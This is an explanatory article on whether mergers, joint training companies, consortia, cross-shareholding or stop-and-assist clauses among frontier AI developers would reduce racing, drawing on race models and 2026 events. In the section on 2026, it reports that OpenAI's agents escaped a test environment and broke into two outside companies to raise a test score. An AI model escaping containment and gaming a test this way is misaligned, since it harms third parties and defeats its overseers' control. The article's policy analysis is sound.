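# Joint AI development projects and mergers as ways to reduce competition between AI developers

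## What would a merger or joint project between AI developers be meant to achieve?

In a merger or joint project, companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems build them together instead. As a safety measure, this is meant to remove a reason to rush. A company that fears its rivals may build such systems first has a reason to test its own less, or release them sooner, than it would without competitors, and its rivals have the same reason to hurry. If they became one organisation, or owned enough of one another, none of them would lose its position by testing for a few more months. "Joint project" covers any arrangement in which former rivals develop AI together, whatever its legal form. A merger is the most complete version, in which two companies become one, with one set of owners and one board.

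Few companies could take part in a merger or joint project between frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train AI systems among the most capable in the world. At the end of 2026, the leading ones in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk runs. Meta also trains large models. Chinese developers are some way behind, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap. Money adds to the rivalry, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both been heading for stock-market listings that could break records, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), although OpenAI has said it will not list this year.

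### Why rivals may spend less on safety than all of them want

The standard account of the problem comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time. Careful development takes time and money that a company could spend on moving faster. When the company that comes first gains the most, one that cuts its safety work gets ahead of its competitors, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting.

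The table illustrates the trap with invented numbers. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to rush. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and nothing by being careful. So A rushes, whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

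More trust between developers can make them careful only if being careful is worth more than rushing when the other developer is careful. Askell and colleagues give the general condition in terms of p, the probability that A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 3p to A, and rushing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Rushing is better by 1 at every value of p, so on these numbers no amount of trust is enough. But if customers or courts punished recklessness, so that rushing past a careful rival was worth 2 instead of 4, rushing would be worth p + 1, and A would be careful if it thought B more likely than not to do the same. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also gain by being early, do not race to the bottom on safety, since regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

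The account assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, but Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. It also assumes that companies face the choice only once. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, and a company has reason to cooperate this year if a rival can retaliate next year. That incentive weakens if progress is so fast that there may be no later chance to retaliate, which is roughly what the heads of these companies began to say in 2026.

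The table also leaves out the public. A serious AI accident would hurt people who never bought the product, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing harms that others bear. So even the outcome where each company gets 3 may involve less safety than society would choose. Combining the companies could resolve the conflict between them without solving this second problem.

### From shared research to a single organisation

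Developers who wanted to reduce competition between them could pool a little of their work or a great deal. The most limited option is to share safety work. Felstead (2025), writing on American competition law, lists joint safety testing, information sharing and the pooling of resources. Some of this already happens. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Developers could pool more through a research consortium, in which firms fund common research but go on selling competing products.

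Common standards go further, because they limit how each company does its own work. Such standards have had mixed results in other industries. Askell and colleagues contrast the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors the scheme and can impose real sanctions.

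The companies might agree to limit how fast they advance, or to stop together if a test reveals something alarming. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, bases the decision to stop on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Up to this point, every company keeps its own models, customers and shareholders. Askell and colleagues say explicitly that cooperation, as they use the term, does not end competition. Companies can agree not to gain an advantage by lowering safety standards and still compete on everything else.

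Rivals can share ownership by setting up a joint venture, a separate company that they own together while otherwise staying independent, or by buying stakes in each other, known as cross-shareholding. A fuller combination is a single organisation, either a merged company or a project under governments, that takes over the former competitors' work. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work people can do). That promise was a step towards this fuller kind of combination.

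### What ownership changes that an agreement does not

Suppose the two companies sign an agreement that imposes a penalty of 2 on whichever rushes. Rushing while the rival is careful is now worth 2, less than the 3 for being careful. Rushing while the rival also rushes is worth −1, less than the 0 for being careful. Each company should therefore be careful whatever the other does. But each would still prefer to rush if it could do so undetected. If the chance of detection is q, a company that rushes expects to gain 1 and lose 2q, so the agreement holds only if q is greater than one half.

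Suppose instead that there is no agreement, but the owners of A and B swap half their shares, so that each group receives half of what both companies earn. If B is careful, A's owners get 3 if A is also careful and 2 if it rushes (half of 4 plus half of 0). If B rushes, they get 2 if A is careful and 1 if it also rushes. A's owners therefore do better in both cases if A is careful, even without inspectors or penalties. With these numbers, any swap above a quarter is enough, while below a quarter each company's owners still gain if it rushes. In a full merger, one board compares the total earnings, which are 6 if both developers are careful, 4 if one rushes and 2 if both rush, and chooses to have both be careful.

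An agreement between developers penalizes certain ways of winning, but each developer still wants to win. Shared ownership gives each a stake in the other's success, so each has less to gain from winning. In Askell and colleagues' terms, this reduces both what a developer loses by being careful when the other is not and what it gains by exploiting the other's caution.

The arithmetic overstates the effect of shared ownership in some ways. It assumes that the people who run a company want whatever gives its shareholders the best return. A share swap does not change the motives of a chief executive who wants to be first for its own sake, or who believes that the rival's system would be the dangerous one. The arithmetic also assumes that A and B are the only developers. If a third developer stays out of the joint project, the original table applies again, with the joint project and the outsider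 in place of A and B.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For years mostly theorists discussed this, but in 2026 developers began to say publicly that competition was stopping them from slowing down. Axios reported that on June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. The worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can follow. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

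*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the frontier companies, came a week later. It described every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace deliberately. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. A tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, with Musk's company missing.

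This is good evidence that people inside the companies believe they face a collective action problem, though it doesn't confirm that they do. They may overestimate the problem somewhat, since OpenAI halted some of its own model training after the break-ins without waiting for its rivals. A company can evidently stop alone for a while after a bad scare, but it is harder to stay slow while the others carry on.

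In September the heads of the companies went further than their staff had. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. The plan has three steps:

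1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that others can check its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once and alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development on the day it was made, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories supported it within nine hours.

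These were calls to slow down together, not to merge. Amodei's second step combines common standards with an agreed pace, which would require the inspection that his first step provides. According to the essay, developers could take the extra time without giving up commercial advantage, and AI companies should compete on safety. A merger would end competition on safety as well as the harmful kind.

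There are reasons to be wary when AI developers call for a slower pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race for market share invites the worst outcomes but observed that Anthropic was winning it, and a leading company has less to fear from a limit on the pace of development than one trying to catch up. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Competition law is an obstacle even to agreeing on a pace. The companies disagree about whether they need an exemption, and a lawsuit already accuses four of them of making an illegal agreement (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

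The US government mostly rejected calls for a slowdown. A few days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause, saying China would not join one, Axios reported. President Trump responded to the essay within two days, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). By October Bessent had softened a little, still criticising "alarmism" but granting that more cooperation between the two countries was desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*).

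Bessent's objection applies differently to a slowdown and to a merger. If American companies slow down together and Chinese companies do not, the American lead shrinks, though Amodei maintains that careful coordination could avoid this. A merger of American companies would also exclude Chinese developers, but it might extend the American lead by pooling researchers and computers. Askell and colleagues note that the further ahead a leading developer is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. A merged developer could therefore take more care without China's consent, provided that merging did make it faster and that it used the extra time for safety.

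## Would fewer developers take fewer risks?

In most mathematical models of a race to build AI, developers spend more on safety when they have fewer competitors. But the simplest models treat a merger as if one of the companies had vanished, even though the merged company would keep using that company's computers and researchers. A company may also do better by letting its rivals merge than by joining them.

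### A race between several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later researchers have extended. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly determines who wins when μ is large, but when μ is small, a weaker team can overtake better ones by taking fewer precautions.

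A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

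1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se, so the team gains εse/μ.
2. With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. This costs it ε/n.
3. If the gain is larger than the cost, every team cuts its safety further, and if it is smaller, every team adds some back. They settle where se/μ = 1/n.

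The equilibrium is therefore s = μ/(ne), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne). If μ/(ne) is more than 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

If μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, four teams each choose a safety level of s = ¼, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If they merge into two teams, s rises to ½ and the chance falls to 50%. If all four stay separate but enmity halves, the chance is also 50%, because the number of teams n and enmity e appear in the formula only as a product. Merging into two teams and also halving enmity reduces the chance to zero.

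A merger lowers the number of developers (n), while cross-shareholding lowers the enmity between them (e). But companies would have to exchange a lot of shares to lower e much. Suppose e starts at 1 and enmity is purely about money. To halve e, two companies would have to swap a third of their shares, so that each company's owners gain half as much from the rival's success as from their own company's. Four companies would each have to give a fifth of their shares to each of the other three, leaving their original owners with two fifths.

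Enmity in this sense need not involve hostility. In a similar model of two countries, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets the loser's payoff in a safe race at 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. They also list joint projects as one way to reduce enmity between them.

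### What the teams know about one another

Real developers know something about their own abilities and usually something about their rivals'. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(ne − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everything, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, at which point the runner-up no longer gains by cutting safety to catch up. With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

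| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four teams, e = 1** | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Four teams, e = ½** | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| **Two teams, e = ½** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row and weakens the effect of a merger. With e = 1, going from four teams to two removes 13 percentage points of risk instead of 25. When everyone knows everything, halving enmity also reduces risk more than halving the number of teams does.

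More teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 4 and e = ½, the chance of disaster is 3.1% with four teams and 4.7% with two, so merging four teams into two would raise the risk by about half. Only teams that know they are weak skimp on safety, and the best of four teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The risk is small either way in this example, and the effect disappears if the teams can see each other's capabilities.

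### Luck, laggards and the prize for coming first

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which a better score makes winning more likely but not certain. How much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chance of winning, so neither state takes much risk. The race generally becomes more dangerous as decisiveness rises. Knowing a rival's capability is safer than not knowing it, except when decisiveness is high.

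The original model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In a version without this assumption, where the loser's tests can go wrong too, both states spend less on safety because part of the benefit of each state's caution goes to the other. A merged developer would keep that benefit, which is an argument for merging that the original model leaves out.

The distance between competitors matters as well as their number. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its risks. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard takes the risk of deploying now, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect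 named in its title. A merger of the two leading companies could therefore make them more careful and the third company more reckless.

Many of these models have only two racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this as a limitation, since the real race may include many companies and states. A two-racer model cannot show what happens when three companies become two.

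Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does vary the number of companies. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, so the lab meets each new level of capability better prepared. But it also delays the lab's earnings and lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least

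Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. On Gan's figures this threshold is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If a single decision-maker set the pace for all of them, it would be 0.25%.

The table gives Gan's results for the "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

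| Arrangement | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| One pace for all, chosen for their joint profit | 69 | 6% |

The differences between rows in this table are more informative than the risk levels, which are not forecasts. Gan fitted the model to a 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Removing one of three labs lowers the risk substantially, but removing the prize for speed lowers it far more, even though all three labs stay separate. In the model, an agreement to split the prize equally, whoever wins, would have the same effect. So the companies might get most of the benefit of a merger by sharing the winnings.

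That conclusion is weaker if the danger is smaller. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe for three racing labs, removing the prize for speed closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common pace, compared with 91% in the main case. The rest of the gap exists because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the others, which a single owner would take into account.

### Merging or watching each other

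A company with no competitors would still take some risks. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that earn more as their technology advances, while each advance raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. They prove that competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, they also stop no later than the point where advancing further would not be worth the risk even to a firm that expected its rival to stay where it was.

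In several versions of the model, the monopolist's stopping point is close to this latest point, so merging the firms would change little. The outcome is much worse if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. When the delays are long, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Merging therefore helps most where rivals cannot check on each other, and good inspection could provide much of the same benefit.

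*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also examines when two profit-seeking firms could hold back without a merger or government intervention. In the pattern it considers, the follower always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause unless they are already too far beyond the safe point. In that case, cooperation fails and both race.

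### What people do in simulated races

Models assume that companies calculate their best strategy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) instead draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies. The players usually fell into a race. Those playing companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Cooperation was hard to achieve and was generally led by governments, through nationalisation or partnerships with companies. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down.

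This gives some support to the models' basic story and a reason to doubt that rivals would combine on their own initiative. But it is weak evidence about how the number of developers affects risk-taking, because nobody varied the number of companies in the games. The findings are also the recollections of the three people who ran the games, and the players had no real shareholders or careers at stake.

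Researchers could easily run thousands of such races with AI models as the players, but the models may be poor substitutes for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played companies that could take either one safe step or one and a half unsafe steps in each round. The paper reports that the models followed extreme policies, while people's choices were more varied.

### The advantage of staying out

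Salant, Switzer and Reynolds showed in *Losses from Horizontal Merger* (1983) that a merger can help the companies that stay out of it more than those that take part. They used the standard Cournot model of competition and assumed identical firms. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) applies a version of this model to AI companies.

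Suppose a single firm would earn 100 in such a market. Four firms would then earn 16 each. If two of them merge, the three remaining firms earn 25 each. The merging pair's combined earnings fall from 32 to 25, while each outsider's earnings rise from 16 to 25, because the merged firm cuts its output to raise the price and the outsiders expand to take its customers. Even if three of the four merge, their combined earnings fall from 48 to about 44. In this model, a merger is profitable only if at least 80% of the firms join.

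The race model produces a similar result. With μ = 1 and e = 1, a team's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by s. Four teams get 1/16 each, so any two together get 1/8. If two merge, the three remaining teams get 1/9 each. The partners' combined payoff falls slightly, while each outsider's payoff rises by more than three quarters because it faces fewer competitors and a lower risk of disaster. Each company would therefore prefer the others to merge.

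Both calculations assume that a merged company is no stronger than either company was before. That assumption fits AI developers poorly, because they could combine their chips and researchers. A stronger merged company might well gain from the deal, which would make a merger easier to arrange. But it would also leave other developers further behind, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the danger of laggards becoming desperate.

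Competitors outside a joint project also limit how long it can wait. In Gan's main case, a common pace for all the labs reduces the chance of catastrophe to 6% because they can take more than four extra years. If they can delay by at most 12 months, the best common pace still leaves a 47% chance. A joint project would be in roughly that position if a determined competitor, perhaps a foreign state, were a year behind it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists an arms race among the drawbacks of a single American project.

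A joint project might instead offer an outsider benefits in return for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. But if the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only when the gap between leader and laggard is within a certain range.

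### Whether pooling research speeds it up

Two companies that combine their computers can do more research than either could alone. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability. A lab that had twice the computing power and used the same share of it for research would complete the takeoff in a little over 14 months instead of 18.

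Each lab in Gan's model has its own computers, so removing a lab also removes its computers. This makes the gain from having two labs instead of three look too large. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models something closer to a merger by holding the industry's total resources fixed. In its model, dividing those resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely. Combining firms without adding resources should therefore make development slower as well as safer.

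Extra resources for each firm always bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. In a crowded race, firms carry on even when they expect success to leave them worse off, because they would suffer anyway if a rival caused a catastrophe. With few firms, success is worth having, and firms can put extra resources towards making AGI safe. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A merger that attracted a lot of new investment would therefore speed up development, but would not necessarily make it more dangerous.

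Companies can also speed up research by sharing what they learn. The standard analysis is d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), which models two competing firms that do research to lower their production costs. When one firm's research lowers its own costs by 1, leaked knowledge lowers the other firm's costs by β. The other firm gains from its own lower costs but loses from its competitor's, and in the model a reduction in its own costs helps it twice as much as an equal reduction in its competitor's costs hurts it. The net effect on the other firm is therefore proportional to 2β − 1.

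A firm acting alone ignores that effect, while firms that plan their research together take it into account. If β is more than one half, each firm's research helps the other, so cooperating firms do more research than they would separately. If β is less than one half, research mainly takes business from the partner, so they do less. A research consortium of AI developers whose methods leak easily could therefore speed up the work that a merger is meant to slow down.

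Yet Gan finds that sharing can slow a race. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that maximises their joint profit. The two results differ because research in the 1988 model is harmless, while in Gan's it raises the risk of catastrophe. Partners who plan together consider how their research helps or harms each other. They will probably do more safety research, since its results help everyone. They will probably do less capability research if they see it mainly as a danger or a way of taking each other's customers, but may well do more if they think it profitable and fairly safe.

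### Whether the race has an end, and whether time buys safety

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when one team wins. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other. In that case the prize for any one step is smaller, and a company that falls behind by being careful this year can catch up next year. Companies would still be under pressure to take risks, especially when they are close together. But perpetual races tend to end with one entrenched leader, so there might eventually be few developers even without a merger.

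The argument for merging also assumes that a slower developer is safer, but that depends on what it learns in the extra time. In Gan's model, a delay gives safety researchers longer to work but also adds months spent with systems that are already dangerous. If the researchers learned nothing in those months, slowing down would only add to the danger, and neither competing labs nor a single owner would choose to do it.

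## Which arrangements could the companies make among themselves?

Developers could combine without a government organising it. They could merge, buy one another, set up a joint company, fund common research or swap shares, or one of them could wind down and help another. These arrangements differ mainly in what the partners pool. A partner would want a frontier developer's chips, staff, research secrets and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned in training). If the partners later separate, they can divide their chips again and staff can return to their old employers, but each partner can keep a copy of the weights and will still know the other's secrets.

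A joint project or merger that fails could be worse than none. Two developers that shared everything and then separated would start with equal capability, and each would know the other's. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, they would then take no precautions, because neither would have a lead it could give up to be more careful.

| Arrangement | What the partners pool | What stays separate | Who still competes | How they could undo it | Motive to race that it removes |
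|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merger** | Everything | Nothing | Outsiders | Split the company, with the same weights and secrets in both halves | Fear of the partner, and profit from beating it |
| **Acquisition** | Everything, under the buyer's control | Nothing, unless the buyer grants some autonomy | Outsiders, and staff who leave to start a rival | Sell the acquired business | The same as a merger |
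| **Joint company for the largest training runs** | Chips, staff and secrets for those runs, and the resulting weights | Further training, products and customers | The partners (in products) and outsiders | Close the joint company; each partner keeps the weights | Fear that the partner will train a stronger model first |
| **Research consortium** | Some research, money and perhaps chips | Weights, products, most staff and secrets | All the members, and outsiders | Stop paying | None, but safety work costs each member less |
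| **Cross-shareholding** | Profits | All development | The partners, less keenly, and outsiders | Sell the shares | Part of the profit from beating the partner |
| **Winding down to help a rival** | The helper's chips, staff and secrets | Possibly the helper's existing products | The rival and outsiders | Start again, if the helper still has the chips and staff | The helper's own reasons to race, and the rival's fear of the helper |

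### Merging with a rival or buying one

In an acquisition, unlike a merger, the owners of one company may take cash and leave, and some of them might put the money into a new competitor. But a cash purchase of a leading developer would be hard to finance. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, values Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI at about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. A buyer would probably have to pay largely in its own shares, which would make the deal much like a merger, except that the buyer's board would stay in charge.

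If the more cautious company buys the other, its board can apply its safety rules to both. If the less cautious company is the buyer, the deal removes a careful developer as well as a competitor. Researchers who had joined the acquired company because of its caution might then leave and start another, which would return the number of developers to what it was before the deal.

### A joint company for the largest training runs

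Suppose developers A and B each have 100 units of computing power, and each would spend 60 on its next large training run and 40 on everything else. They set up a joint company, which each half owns, and each gives it 60 units and the staff who manage such runs. They also promise not to train anything that large on their own. The joint company trains one model, and A and B each get a copy of the weights. Each then trains its copy further, for instance to write software or act as an agent, and sells the result under its own name.

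A and B would have used 120 units to train two similar models separately. The joint company needs only 60 to train one model of the same size. Using the other 60 for testing makes development safer, but if the company uses all 120 to train a model twice as large, it may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than either partner could have alone. The founding agreement would need to specify how the company will use the spare units, since "we will pool our training" allows both.

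A and B no longer compete to train the strongest underlying model, but they still compete on price, reliability and features, which is good for customers. They also still compete in ways that affect safety. Both receive the weights on the same day, so if A tests its product for six months and B for three, B can sell its product for three months before A does. Each can also race to add new abilities through further training. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July were trying to get a higher test score. Models probably learn that kind of behaviour mostly in further training, which A and B would each still control.

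The promise not to run large training projects alone is also weak if it applies only above a fixed amount of computing power, because each partner can train a model just below the limit. Critch and Krueger (2020) say in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that published limits of this kind may work like speed limits, which most drivers stay very close to.

How A and B pay for the shared model also affects how hard they race. If each pays a fixed fee, each keeps whatever it earns by rushing. But suppose each pays the joint company a fraction r of its earnings, and the joint company divides the money equally between them. Each then ends up with 1 − r/2 of its own earnings and r/2 of the other's, exactly as if they had swapped that fraction of their shares. In the invented example used earlier, a company got 4 by rushing past a careful rival and 3 if both were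 careful, and a share swap made caution pay only if it was larger than a quarter. The royalty must therefore be more than half of earnings:

- At 60%, a company that rushes past a careful rival keeps 1.6 and gets 1.2 back from the joint company. Its total of 2.8 is less than the 3 it would get by being careful.
- At 40%, it keeps 2.4 and gets 0.8 back. Its total is 3.2, so it rushes.

A royalty of more than half would probably raise prices, and competition law might forbid it. If the joint company charged a more ordinary fee, it would end competition over training but leave competition over products nearly as intense as before.

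### Sharing research or sharing profits

Developers would pool less in a research consortium. Felstead suggests that they could share computing power for safety work, which would help the smaller ones most, and jointly build models for use in safety tests. The closest example so far is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023 to advance safety research and identify good practice (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*), and Amazon and Meta have since joined. According to Felstead, the Forum has a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary scheme for sharing information. A full consortium would also run a common research programme for its members.

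A consortium can make precautions less expensive, though it does not reduce the reward for coming first. In the same example, rushing was always worth 1 more than being careful, so shared research would have to raise the payoff from being careful by more than 1 to change anyone's choice. It might do that for precautions that are expensive because they are technically difficult, but it would do little for those that simply take time, because a three-month delay means three months of lost sales however good the research is.

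Cross-shareholding reduces how much each company gains by beating the other. It involves no exchange of weights or secrets, so it doesn't speed up either company's work, whereas pooling chips or researchers might. But it is the easiest arrangement to undo. A company about to rush past its partner could first sell its shares in that partner, so the two would need to forbid sales for long enough to prevent this.

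Microsoft's investments partly resemble this idea. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ehsan reports that it booked a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in one quarter of 2026. Microsoft gains if either company does well, but OpenAI gains nothing from Anthropic's success, so OpenAI's managers have as much reason as before to want to beat Anthropic.

### Winding down to help a rival

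The best-known example of this arrangement is OpenAI's 2018 stop-and-assist clause, a promise to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI. The wording Felstead quotes does not define assistance, which could range from a few months of advice to handing over every chip and researcher. The clause also does not mention payment, so unless the two companies agreed on one, the helper's owners would be giving up their share of the gains from AGI.

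Such a promise could reduce the pressure late in a race, since the leader would no longer need to hurry to stay ahead of the helper. Its effect earlier in the race is less clear. If A and B both promise to help whichever of them gets close first, each still wants to receive the help rather than give it, and may work faster as a result. Sharing the eventual profits would weaken that motive, and so would requiring the leader to be safety-conscious, provided that A and B could agree on what that means.

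### Systems that neither partner can run alone

In all these arrangements, a partner with a full copy of the weights can break the agreement and carry on alone. The researchers Critch and Krueger proposed research that might prevent this through "shareable execution control", which gives each of several parties control over some part of how an AI system runs. A developer that fears the risks another developer might take with a new technology could offer the other developer some direct control over its own use of the technology and get the same in return. Critch and Krueger connect this with "avoiding races by sharing control".

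Critch and Krueger describe several ways to do it:

1. The system runs only after several people have each entered a password. This is simple, but it protects nothing if one partner has an unlocked copy.
2. The partners use secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography in which several computers calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another.
3. The partners split the trained model into components and keep them in different places, so that each holds a part that is useless by itself. Critch and Krueger mention this for cases where cryptography alone would not be secure enough. It relies on training being very expensive, since otherwise a partner could just train a replacement for the missing part.

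Shared control would make joint ownership more attractive because a partner would no longer have to rely only on a contract. A company might agree to put its best research into a joint model if the other could not leave with the result. Because neither could take the finished model, two equally matched developers would also be less likely to resume the race. In the example of A and B, the joint company could keep the weights divided and let the partners do further training only on its own machines, where it could monitor their work.

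These methods slow a system down. Secure multi-party computation takes far more computation than ordinary processing, and a model split between two sites has to send data back and forth for every answer. That would be a heavy burden for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Partners might accept the slowdown while testing a model and drop these methods once they had agreed to release it.

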